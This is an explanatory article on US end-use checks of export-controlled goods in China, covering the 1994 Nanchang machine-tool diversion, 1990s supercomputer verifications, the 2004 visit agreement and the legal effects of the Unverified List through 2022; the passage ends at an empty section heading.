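# US end-use checks in China and the Unverified List: what the record means for verifying where AI chips go

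## What an end-use check is and why it needs the host government

An end-use check is a visit by a US official to a foreign company that wants to buy, or has already received, export-controlled American goods. The official checks whether the company is what it claims to be, or whether the goods are where the seller said they would be and are being used as the buyer described. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses these exports and enforces the controls on them, makes more than a thousand such visits a year worldwide. In mainland China, it can make them only when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) agrees. The two governments have argued over that condition since the 1990s, when the goods at issue were machine tools and computers. The goods now include the chips that run AI systems.

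### The machines at Nanchang

A 1994 sale of used machinery shows what the condition means in practice. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker, was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, and sold its machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought for both the military and commercial aviation. The machines had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. That September, the Commerce Department licensed the export on condition that CATIC use the machines only for airliners it was building with McDonnell Douglas and keep them in one place until a new machining center was ready.

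In March 1995 McDonnell Douglas inventoried the machines, as the license required, and reported that six of them had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, a maker of fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. No US officer went to Nanchang to inspect them. Embassy officials stayed away because the Chinese government objected to American checks on goods already delivered, according to *Export Controls* (1996), a report on the affair by GAO, Congress's audit agency. McDonnell Douglas staff did get into the factory, where they found a hydraulic press in a new building designed specifically for it.

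Commerce refused to let the machines stay and approved a move to the Shanghai factory that assembled the airliners. An embassy official finally saw them there in April 1996, packed in more than a hundred crates. The official could not inspect every crate but found parts of each machine except the press, which had not yet left Nanchang.

Nanchang had let its supplier in, so the consent the embassy lacked was the government's. Today the company still has to agree to a visit, and MOFCOM has to approve it under terms that the two countries set in an exchange of letters in 2004.

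### What BIS controls

The machines were dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS regulates trade in such items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license is the government's permission for a particular export, and it often carries conditions like those in the CATIC sale. A license exception lets the exporter ship without a license if the shipment meets conditions BIS has set in advance. Many ordinary consumer goods need neither. BIS may visit the buyer in any of these cases, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for companies that trade with China.

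The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A buyer may also need BIS's permission to resell it to a third country or transfer it to another user in the same country. The EAR also covers some goods that have never been in the United States. A foreign-made product bound for China is generally exempt only if less than 25 percent of it is controlled American content. Certain foreign-made chips and chip-making machines are covered because they are products of American technology or software.

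### From an analyst's desk to a rating

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. A pre-license check is meant to establish whether the buyer is genuine and reliable before Commerce decides on a license application. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, when officials can inspect the goods. In the CATIC sale, Commerce skipped the pre-license check because the machining center that was to receive the machines did not yet exist.

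The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the fullest outline of the procedure for a post-shipment verification. First, an analyst called an export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. Kurland (2024), testifying to a Senate subcommittee as a senior BIS official in *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, indicated what counts as risky: technologies such as AI, supercomputers and machine tools, and buyers with ties to the armed forces, intelligence services or arms makers of rival states.

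After choosing a transaction, the analyst notifies an export control officer, a BIS officer posted abroad. BIS also sends the request to the host government, which since October 2022 has had 60 days to make the visit possible. If the government gives permission, the officer goes to the company, tries to account for the goods and asks how the company is using them.

It is easier to check where an item is than what it is used for. When US agencies debated the CATIC licenses in 1994, one official pointed out that McDonnell Douglas staff on site could see that a machine was making something other than airliner parts, but could not tell whether those parts were military or commercial. Others made a similar complaint about the meters that the licenses required on the machines, which recorded how long a machine had run but not what it had made.

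The officer's findings go back to the analyst, who recommends one of three ratings to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows the analyst ten days for a favorable result and five for either of the other two.

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS does next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company is using the item in full compliance with the license and the rules | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion (moving the item to a user, place or purpose that BIS did not authorize) | Opens an investigative lead and adds the company to an internal watch list |
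| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Adds the company to the watch list; may refer the case to special agents |

BIS uses the watch list to screen license applications, and it examines later applications more closely if they involve a listed company. A good rating has commercial value because BIS also considers a buyer's proven reliability when it reviews licenses.

BIS can also place foreign parties on the public Unverified List when it cannot confirm their legitimacy and reliability through an end-use check. Exporters may not use license exceptions to supply these parties and must keep additional records. The Entity List is harsher. It names parties that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or pose a significant risk of acting, against American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them almost anything subject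 to the EAR, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

### Who makes the visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists only eleven officer positions for this work: two in Beijing, two in Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. Officers cover regions, and BIS assigns both China and South Korea to the Beijing office. The officers also brief local companies on US export rules and deal with local export control authorities.

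Some other official counts differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives twelve export control officers, probably because it includes Ottawa, where BIS elsewhere reports an analyst and no officer. At a House hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said only eleven officers were conducting checks overseas. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau had 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas" and asked for money to raise the number to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler did not break down the 25, which may include other staff or posts that BIS had funded but not yet filled, so eleven remains the safest number for export control officers.

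BIS completed over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in the last full fiscal year before its 2025 request. That would average about 130 for each of the eleven officers if they had made them all, but special agents from the United States make the visits in regions that no officer covers.

### Where American authority stops

Export control officers are special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the United States, BIS special agents can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods, according to the bureau's *Export Administration* page. An officer posted to Beijing has none of those powers there. Before taking up a post abroad, the agent is sworn into the Foreign Commercial Service, Commerce's corps of trade diplomats, under a limited appointment, and then works from an embassy or consulate. When Kurland listed BIS's powers for the Senate, he said it can "inspect dual-use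 items anywhere in the United States" and can "conduct end-use checks" overseas.

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, which Congress enacted in 2018, allows the Secretary of Commerce to "conduct prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications" and to carry out investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law". It replaced the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had lapsed in 2001 but whose provisions presidents had kept in effect by executive order. The 1979 act's text, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), expressly placed such checks "outside the United States". The change in wording makes little practical difference in China, because Congress can authorize American officials to visit a company there but cannot oblige the company to receive them. International law also bars one state's officers from exercising police powers on another's territory without its consent.

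US law can bind a machine in Nanchang through the people who still need something from the United States. An American exporter who breaks the conditions of a license faces prosecution at home, and a foreign buyer who breaks them risks losing the next shipment. Six weeks after it learned of the diversion to Nanchang, Commerce suspended the licenses for four more machines CATIC had bought, which were still in New York. Commerce could not retrieve the six machines in Nanchang itself. A senior Commerce official told GAO that CATIC's written promise about how it would use the machines had given Washington the leverage to insist on the move to Shanghai.

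This kind of pressure is much better suited to a company deciding whether to allow a check than to a ministry, because the company wants the goods. MOFCOM does not apply for American licenses, and when it withholds consent, the penalty falls on a company that may have had no say in the decision.

### Four reasons for a missing check

The reasons why a check does not take place differ a good deal in what they reveal about the buyer.

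The company may refuse to cooperate, either by turning the officer away or by showing the officer an office but not the workshop. Refusal is some evidence against the company but not proof that it diverted goods, because it may be protecting trade secrets.

An officer may also find no company at the address on the shipping documents. This can be an important finding because the buyer may be a front company, created to put a harmless name on the paperwork. In September 2023, US prosecutors alleged that Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, had used shell companies there to conceal that American micro-displays, which have uses in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles, were going to Russia.

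A third possibility is that the government delays or refuses the check, as at Nanchang. The company may be willing to receive the officer, but BIS learns nothing about it and cannot easily tell whether the ministry is protecting this particular buyer or is in a dispute with Washington about something else. Such obstruction comes and goes. According to Kurland, China had allowed no check for more than two years before the United States changed its policy in October 2022. New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told a House hearing in February 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays.

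The rating system does not clearly separate these three cases. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a check can be rated unverified for reasons that include "restricted access to facilities," a company that does not cooperate, and a company the officer cannot find. The rating is the same whether a factory manager or a ministry restricts access.

Finally, BIS itself may fail to carry out a check that neither the company nor the Chinese government has refused. The check then gets no rating and stays open in the bureau's case system. The system cannot alert anyone that a check is overdue, so supervisors have to look through the entries one at a time. The inspector general's auditors found 23 verifications in China and Hong Kong, on exports from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, that BIS had approved but never carried out. They attributed this to weak oversight within the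 bureau, whose managers learned of the missed checks from the audit.

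## Refusals over computers and the 2004 visit agreement

Starting in the early 1980s, American officials asked to inspect controlled goods after delivery to China. Chinese officials refused, citing national sovereignty, but sales continued. By the time Congress took up the problem in 1997, American companies were selling China more than a hundred fast computers a year without individual licenses.

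The Clinton administration had loosened the controls on these computers in 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers by risk, with China in the third alongside Russia, India, Israel and 46 others. Exporters could now ship a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to a civilian buyer in a third-tier country without a license, and they decided for themselves whether the buyer was civilian. Companies used such machines to run websites and model car crashes, but a government could use them to design nuclear weapons. China bought 23 of these computers in 1996 and 123 in 1997.

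Exporters could be wrong about who the buyer was. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the machine went to Changsha, to a recipient the reseller described to Sun as an educational institute. When an American commercial officer in Beijing asked about the institute, China's foreign trade ministry denied that the institute had any connection with the military. The ministry later called back to say that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. The ministry would not help retrieve the computer, but Sun got it back in November 1997.

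Twelve days later a new defense act became law. Sales like this one, and others to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, had persuaded Congress that exporters did not always know their customers. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before each such sale, giving government agencies ten days to object and demand a license application. It also required Commerce to make a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a third-tier country, whether or not the sale was licensed, but set no deadline for these checks.

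### One computer out of 191

Commerce told its officers to record each machine's serial number, ask who had remote access to it, and note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. For the first year under the act, Commerce reported to Congress on 390 computer exports. GAO published the results in 1999.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
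| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

In fiscal year 1998, Commerce sent teams of agents to Russia twice and to Israel, Egypt and India once each, but it sent none to China. One of these visits found two computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user.

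China's refusal was only part of the reason for its low figure. In June 1998 the two governments agreed on a procedure for visits, and China would not allow checks on the 105 computers that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later without an end-user certificate, a Chinese government document that the new procedure required. Commerce bears much of the responsibility for those 82 because it did not require exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999. Requests to see the last three were still pending.

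Commerce told GAO that asking to visit the other 187 machines would be futile. GAO answered that the law still required a check on every one. The missing checks did not delay new sales. Between February 1998 and March 1999, the US government let exporters proceed without a license on 442 of the 503 computer sales they proposed to China.

### The terms of 1998

The June 1998 arrangement was not legally binding, and the Clinton administration kept its text secret because it expected China to object to publication. According to congressional investigators who read it, China's foreign trade ministry, MOFCOM's predecessor, decided whether and when a visit took place, and its own officials conducted the visit. American diplomats could attend if invited. China would not allow a visit once a computer had been in the country for six months.

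Even so, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced in 2000 that it had completed its hundredth check in China since the 1998 summit. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers. Commerce Secretary Norman Mineta called this a good sign of cooperation but did not say what the checks had found. His assistant secretary for export enforcement, Amanda DeBusk, said it had taken more than 15 years to get China to agree to visits.

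In May 1999, National Journal reported that a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox wanted instead to pressure China into accepting a verification system with unannounced inspections. The committee proposed that if China refused, the United States should sell it only slower computers or deny the licenses.

In July 1999 the administration raised the speed above which civilian buyers in third-tier countries needed a license from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. Commerce still had to check every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, and it warned GAO that this would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO pointed out that Commerce had no analysis showing when that would happen. Still, a rule that requires a visit to every machine above a fixed speed will cover more machines as ordinary computers improve.

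By October 2003, Kenneth Juster, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was complaining that China still restricted most of his bureau's efforts to carry out checks that were routine in more than 85 other countries, according to the State Department's news service (USINFO 2003). GAO reported in January 2004 that China, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year and required them to follow set protocols. Russia and Hong Kong did not ask for advance notice. Commerce had approved 2,644 licenses for China in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, more than for any other country that GAO counted as a concern.

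### The letters of April 2004

The two governments announced their exchange of letters, the End-Use Visit Understanding, at a trade meeting on April 21, 2004. Its text is classified.

*The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American government summary of the meeting, describes the agreement in one sentence, as providing procedures for visits and a mechanism for consultations on other problems that might arise. The summary leaves out how much notice BIS must give, who escorts the officer and whether China may still cap the number of visits.

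GAO said in 2008 that the agreement had increased the number of checks China would allow. It also reported that the procedures required an End-User Statement, which MOFCOM issues for a particular purchase. American rules required exporters to obtain one for certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000. Like the certificates of 1998, these statements meant that MOFCOM knew about a sale before an American officer asked to see the goods.

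BIS began with a backlog of inspections. In May 2004 Juster, just back from Beijing, told a panel of business executives that the agreement allowed his officers to make more than 20 high-priority inspections and that some had already begun. Companies that passed would become eligible for more licensed exports (Odessey 2004, *Export Controls Aimed at China Facing Administration Opposition*).

In a speech that October, Juster made the same offer to governments. He said BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it the access it needed, but not for those that denied access or made it too difficult. He cited India, which had agreed to measures to ensure that buyers used American goods as the rules required. In return, the United States had eased controls on exports to India's commercial space program and to some of its nuclear power plants.

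China was getting a similar bargain, in which it allowed visits in return for trade. Neither government announced any penalty for refusing a visit. BIS had created the Unverified List in 2002, but a listing then only warned exporters to take extra care. By refusing, China would mainly lose easier licensing, so MOFCOM had a reason to cooperate as long as Washington was willing to sell China more technology.

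### No resistance and no diversion

Juster told reporters after the speech that his teams were making their visits on the schedule worked out in April without "any resistance" and had so far found no diversion (USINFO, *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004).

This is good evidence that China was cooperating, but weaker evidence that no one was diverting American goods. The agreement was less than six months old, there had probably been few visits, and companies had time to prepare because the visits were scheduled.

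BIS agents had also rated some checks favorable without seeing the item. GAO found 62 such cases among the 428 post-shipment verifications it reviewed from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in China and seven other countries of concern. Staff at nine of the 25 companies that GAO contacted in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said the American officials had never mentioned the license conditions. In June 2003, BIS began requiring agents to train before each trip and carry a copy of the conditions, but only two agents had received the training by that December.

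Commerce made a more thorough check in February 2003, when it assembled a team of Commerce and Defense Department engineers to inspect a chipmaking tool in China. The engineers spent a day learning how the tool worked and how to tell whether its owner was obeying the license, then examined it and concluded that the company had complied. Even a check like this covers only the day of the visit. Commerce told GAO that a post-shipment verification could not provide "a lifetime guarantee of compliance."

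It is hard to judge how much access improved after 2004, because Commerce stopped disclosing the numbers. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, it approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, 903 of which required a post-shipment verification. GAO knew how many of these checks had taken place, but Commerce would not let it publish the figure, arguing that publication would help violators see where the bureau was looking. GAO said only that such checks "remain limited."

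In April 2006 the two governments set up a working group on high technology and strategic trade, to meet twice a year under a senior BIS official and the head of MOFCOM's science and technology department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) praised the progress so far but described the group as a new mechanism for "full implementation" of the 2004 agreement, which suggests that the two sides had not yet fully implemented it.

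### A promise the plants could not keep

The following year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered selected Chinese companies a larger version of the same bargain. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), a rule BIS published that June, imposed new controls on goods that an exporter knew were for military use in China. It also created the Validated End-User program, under which trusted civilian companies could be approved to receive specified goods, including some chipmaking equipment, without a separate license for each sale. In return, they had to keep records, use the goods only for civilian purposes at approved sites, and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

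BIS checked each applicant's ownership, its history with American licenses and any intelligence about it. A committee from several departments then had to approve the company unanimously. The first five companies, approved in October 2007, included the chipmaker SMIC and the Chinese arm of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment. Together the five accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006. The committee approved them without a visit because its members already knew them from years of license applications.

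MOFCOM objected at once. Its spokesman, Wang Xinpei, expressed "strong dissatisfaction" that Washington had not consulted China enough and said American officials should not visit the companies without the ministry's permission, according to Export Law Blog (2007). The ministry also prohibited all Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its consent, and it asked Commerce not to approve more companies until the two sides had agreed on how the reviews would work. The five companies had promised BIS access that they could not grant without the ministry's consent.

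In September 2008, GAO reported that Commerce might be unable to carry out the reviews because the two governments had no agreement specific to the program. MOFCOM was willing to use the 2004 procedures in the meantime, but those depended on End-User Statements, which the program did not require. In April 2008, Commerce had asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. The program was supposed to save companies paperwork, but one company told GAO that some of its suppliers kept using ordinary licenses to avoid the extra paperwork and delay that the statements involved.

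Commerce asked for one review under the 2004 procedures. Chinese officials were receptive, but the two sides postponed the visit while they negotiated new terms.

Commerce was not ready to conduct the reviews either. In March 2008, nine months after the program began, the export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know of any procedures for them. By September, Commerce had only a draft on how to choose which companies to visit, and it planned to decide case by case how to conduct each review. Few exporters were using the program. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under it.

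GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had both an agreement and proper procedures. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 agreement covered every kind of export control inspection in China.

Three months later, Commerce was evaluating "all options," which now included suspension, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), issued on December 17. Mancuso said Commerce could check facilities in China under the existing framework and had recently done so, but he did not say whether any belonged to the five companies. He said the lack of special procedures posed no security risk but reduced the program's benefits for trade.

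Less than four weeks later the two sides had a deal, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on January 13 in *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009). The threat to suspend may have helped, since Chinese companies would have lost a privilege. But the talks had been under way for months and the Bush administration had a week left in office, so both sides had other reasons to finish. This agreement is classified too. Commerce officials later told GAO that the reviews had begun, and GAO marked its recommendations as implemented.

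In January 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved one more company in China for the program, according to its *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users* (2010). BIS later withdrew validated end-user status from three Chinese facilities, effective at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

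## How the Unverified List became a legal restriction, 2002–2019

In June 2002, two years before the visit agreement with China, BIS began publishing the names of foreign companies and institutes that American officials had tried and failed to check. Nine of the eleven organizations on the first Unverified List were in China, including an aircraft factory in Guizhou, an airport construction company in Beijing and two that surveyed oil wells.

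The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the list in a 2002 notice, *List of Unverified Persons in Foreign Countries*. BIS wrote that officials had been unable to check the listed parties for reasons outside the US government's control. Those reasons could include a lack of cooperation from the buyer or the host government, but BIS did not specify which applied to each party.

A listing was a "red flag" that obliged exporters to make inquiries before selling to the listed party. An exporter who was satisfied that the sale would not break the EAR or contribute to weapons proliferation could go ahead without a license. One who still had doubts was supposed to drop the sale, apply to BIS for a license, or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

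Even with officers abroad and access to intelligence, BIS had been unable to confirm that these buyers were legitimate. It now expected private companies to satisfy themselves that they were, and the notice did not explain what evidence would be enough. When BIS rewrote the rules in 2013, it said it was responding to public concerns about how to deal with such a warning.

### Who prevented the check

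In August 2008, BIS added obstruction of an end-use check to its examples of conduct that could put a company on the Entity List. Obstruction included denying access, withholding information and giving false information. A factory that turned away an officer could now end up on either the Unverified List or the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the overlap in December 2013 with *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), which took effect the following month. Under the revised rules, a company's own refusal to cooperate is a reason to put it on the Entity List but not the Unverified List. The Unverified List is for cases in which BIS cannot confirm that a company is legitimate but lacks the evidence to accuse it of wrongdoing.

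The test for listing is in section 744.15(c) of the EAR. BIS may list a foreign party to a transaction if it cannot verify the party's "bona fides," meaning its legitimacy and reliability as a user or recipient of American goods, because officials could not satisfactorily complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control. The regulation gives three examples:

- The company cannot show what happened to the goods.
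- Officials cannot confirm that the company exists or is genuine, for instance because they cannot find or contact it.
- The host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

The public list does not show why a party was added, because BIS publishes only the party's name, its address and the date it was added. BIS is not allowed to list a company merely because BIS itself failed to carry out a check.

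BIS also stopped listing parties solely because they were connected to a listed company. Since 2013 it has had to attempt a check on the affiliate itself before listing it. The bureau removed all 36 names from the old list and started again.

The word "may" gave BIS considerable discretion. The rule set no deadline for listing an unchecked company and required no further step if the host government kept refusing checks. In October 2022, BIS set 60-day deadlines and made a government's sustained refusal a ground for adding companies to the Entity List.

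### What the exporter must do

A listing has three legal effects, each in a different part of the EAR.

Under section 740.2(a)(17), exporters may not use any license exception if a listed party is involved in the transaction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, the restriction generally applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. The exporter has to apply for a license instead, so BIS can review the sale before the goods leave.

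Section 744.15(b) requires an exporter to obtain a signed statement from the listed party before shipping goods that need no license. The same rule applies to companies that reexport American goods from another country or transfer them within China.

Section 758.1(b)(8) requires exporters to use the Automated Export System, the government's electronic filing system, to report every export of physical goods to a listed party, whatever its value. When BIS wrote the rule, exporters had to report other shipments only if the goods needed a license or were worth more than a certain amount. Software and technology sent electronically are exempt from this requirement, but not from the other two.

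FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List* reports that Paul DiVecchio, an export compliance consultant, said the filings make it easier for BIS to detect violations. BIS once deleted the filing requirement from its regulations by accident. It restored the requirement in 2014 in a rule that also added 29 names to the list, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*.

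### What the buyer promises

The wording of the buyer's statement has not changed since 2013, judging by the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the government's online text of section 744.15 as of August 2026. Someone with the authority to bind the company must sign and date the statement. The company must give its physical addresses (a post office box is not enough) and declare what it will use the goods for, who will use them and which country they will end up in. It promises not to use the goods or pass them on in any way that the EAR prohibits. It also agrees to provide copies of the statement and of the other export records that the EAR requires it to keep.

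In the statement, the buyer agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR in any transaction it took part in during the previous five years, not just on the new sale. A laboratory that signs the statement to buy a cheap instrument also agrees to let BIS check much more valuable equipment it bought years earlier. BIS designed the statement this way so that it could settle the doubts that led to the listing as well as any about the new sale.

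Cooperation includes "facilitating the timely conduct of the check", which a Chinese company cannot do on its own authority. The statement makes no exception for a company whose government refuses the visit, so a Chinese buyer that signs it is in the same position as the five companies in the Validated End-User program.

The exporter keeps the statement in its own files. It can use one statement for repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties, as long as it logs each shipment. BIS said the statement would help it take enforcement action if the buyer broke the rules.

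### One laboratory, three sets of rules

The Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research, a laboratory in Shanghai, shows how much the two lists differ. BIS added it to the Unverified List in April 2019, and the government's End-User Review Committee added it to the Entity List in June 2020, according to notices in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2019, 2020).

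Suppose an American company wants to sell the laboratory an ordinary oven, which needs no license for China and is too cheap to require an electronic filing. It also wants to send a replacement part for a scientific instrument it sold the laboratory. The part is on the US control list but qualifies for a license exception.

| The laboratory's status | What the exporter must do to send the oven | What the exporter must do to send the part |
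|---|---|---|
| On neither list | Look out for signs of a prohibited use or user, then ship | Confirm that the sale meets the conditions of the exception, then ship |
| On the Unverified List | Obtain the signed statement, file an electronic record, then ship | Apply for a license; if BIS grants it, file an electronic record and ship |
| On the Entity List | Apply for a license, which BIS will presumably deny | Apply for a license, which BIS will presumably deny |

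While the laboratory is on the Unverified List, the exporter can still send the oven without asking BIS, and the listing may delay it by only a few days if the laboratory signs promptly. The part is a bigger problem because the exporter now needs BIS's permission to send it, and the laboratory's instrument may stand idle until the part arrives.

Goods that already needed a license require no signed statement, because BIS will examine the sale anyway. But by October 2022, BIS's policy was to order a pre-license check on every new application involving a listed party until BIS had completed a successful check, according to *美国商务部“未经核实清单”的“脱单”攻略* (闫 and 马, 2022), a guide to getting off the list by two lawyers at the Chinese firm JunHe. MOFCOM can therefore hold up sales to the laboratory that need a license, including the replacement part, by continuing to refuse checks.

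Once the laboratory is on the Entity List, the exporter needs a license even for the oven. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds Thirty-Three Entities* explains that the June 2020 entries for the laboratory and 23 other organizations cover every item subject to the EAR. No license exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the exporter will probably lose the sale.

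The reasons for the decisions also differed. The government put the 24 organizations on the Entity List because it had determined that their activities were contrary to American national security. A year earlier, BIS had said only that it could not complete a check on the laboratory. BIS makes decisions about the Unverified List, while the End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments, makes decisions about the Entity List, according to the law firm WSGR.

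### Getting off the list

BIS must remove a party from the Unverified List once it has verified the party's legitimacy by completing a pre-license check or post-shipment verification. BIS included this commitment at the suggestion of the only public commenter on the draft rule.

A listed company has to request removal in writing, with reasons and evidence. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, a BIS official, makes the final decision. In 2002, BIS allowed listed parties to use its ordinary appeals procedure, but the 2013 rule ended that right.

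If the host government prevents the check, BIS may accept another form of proof, deciding case by case whether it is sufficient. BIS suggested that an American exporter could visit the company at its request and send the government enough information to answer its questions. McDonnell Douglas had a similar role at Nanchang. But an exporter hoping to make another sale has an interest in a favorable finding.

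The JunHe lawyers told Chinese companies that leaving the Unverified List was very easy compared with leaving the Entity List, because BIS needed only to complete the check. That is reasonable advice for an honest company if its government is willing to arrange a visit. If the government is unwilling, the company has to persuade either MOFCOM to arrange one or BIS to accept other evidence.

### Innocent companies can still lose business

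A company can be listed because of a clerical mistake. If an exporter puts a buyer's old address on a license application, officials may go there, find nobody and list the buyer, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Recent Unverified List (UVL) Designations in China and Elsewhere*. Steptoe advised companies to publish their current names and addresses in English and keep good transaction records.

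BIS expected the 2013 rule to cost American exporters very little. It pointed out that they could copy the statement from the regulations and send it to the buyer to sign, and that applying for a license was free. This is probably a fair estimate of the cost of the paperwork, but it leaves out the cost to a company on the list whose suppliers stop selling to it.

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Reuters that suppliers sometimes treat a listing as an embargo because of the hassle. "It has a practical effect that's greater than the legal effect," he said (Bartz and Freifeld, 2019, *U.S. puts 37 Chinese companies and schools on red-flag 'unverified' list*).

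This is partly because many exporters use software to screen their customers against government lists. The software flags companies on the Unverified List, and exporters who are unsure what the list means may avoid them. Steptoe thought the extra documents especially deterred businesses that make many sales at low margins. It also said that American and foreign companies regularly traded with listed parties, so a listing is far from completely cutting a company off. Neither Wolf nor Steptoe estimated how much business listed companies lose.

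A listing can also damage a company's reputation because outsiders may take it as a sign that the company refused to cooperate. For example, Bartz and Freifeld wrote that Commerce puts organizations on the Unverified List if they "decline to answer questions" about how they use American goods, but since the 2013 rule, such a refusal has been a reason to put them on the Entity List instead.

These commercial losses give listed companies a reason to ask MOFCOM to let the inspectors in.

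### The April 2019 additions

On April 11, 2019, BIS added 50 parties to the list. The Federal Register notice names 37 in mainland China and six in Hong Kong, though FreightWaves reported 36 and seven. Four of the others were in the United Arab Emirates, two in Malaysia and one in Indonesia. BIS removed ten parties the same day, including three in China.

The new Chinese entries included Renmin University in Beijing, Tongji University in Shanghai and five institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS listed Xi'an Jiaotong University twice, once under its own name and once for its School of Electrical Engineering. It also listed makers of lasers, optics and aircraft parts, and a technical center belonging to Aisin, a Japanese car-parts manufacturer.

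In the same notice, BIS added a ninth address to its entry for Ling Ao Electronic Technology, a Hong Kong company that had two other names and had been on the list since 2015. BIS had found that the company was receiving American exports at that address.

For all 50 additions, BIS gave the explanation that it could not satisfactorily complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. Officials almost certainly had no trouble finding Renmin University, so either the university could not account for some goods or someone had prevented the check. Exporters could not tell which from the notice.

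BIS let goods already on their way to a listed party on April 11 continue under the old rules if they left the United States before May 13.

On the day the listings took effect, Gao Feng, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce, said the United States had smeared Chinese companies and disrupted normal trade. He accused it of abusing national security and export control rules and demanded that it remove the companies from the list as soon as possible.

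Eleven weeks later, in a June notice in the Federal Register (2019), BIS removed eight of the 37, saying it had verified them through end-use checks. MOFCOM had evidently allowed these checks, and the listings may have encouraged it to do so. But BIS did not say when it requested the checks or when they took place, and some may already have been under way in April.

All eight were companies. The universities and the academy's institutes stayed on the list. So did the Beijing Institute of Nanoenergy and Nanosystems, whose name BIS corrected after getting it wrong in April.

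## Checks in China stop and Washington sets a 60-day deadline, 2020–2022

Less than a year after BIS cleared those eight companies, its officers stopped getting into Chinese factories and laboratories. Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told the Senate Banking Committee that before BIS changed its policy in October 2022, the Chinese government "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years" (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). His deputy, Kevin Kurland, used the same words in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

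The halt probably began in early 2020, but it must have ended before October 2022. The drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics says Commerce officials inspected one of its sites in June 2022, with MOFCOM's help. On October 7, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them. Seven of the nine had been on the list only since February, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Axelrod and Kurland may have meant the period from early 2020 to the spring of 2022, which does come to a little over two years.

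### The pandemic and the calendar

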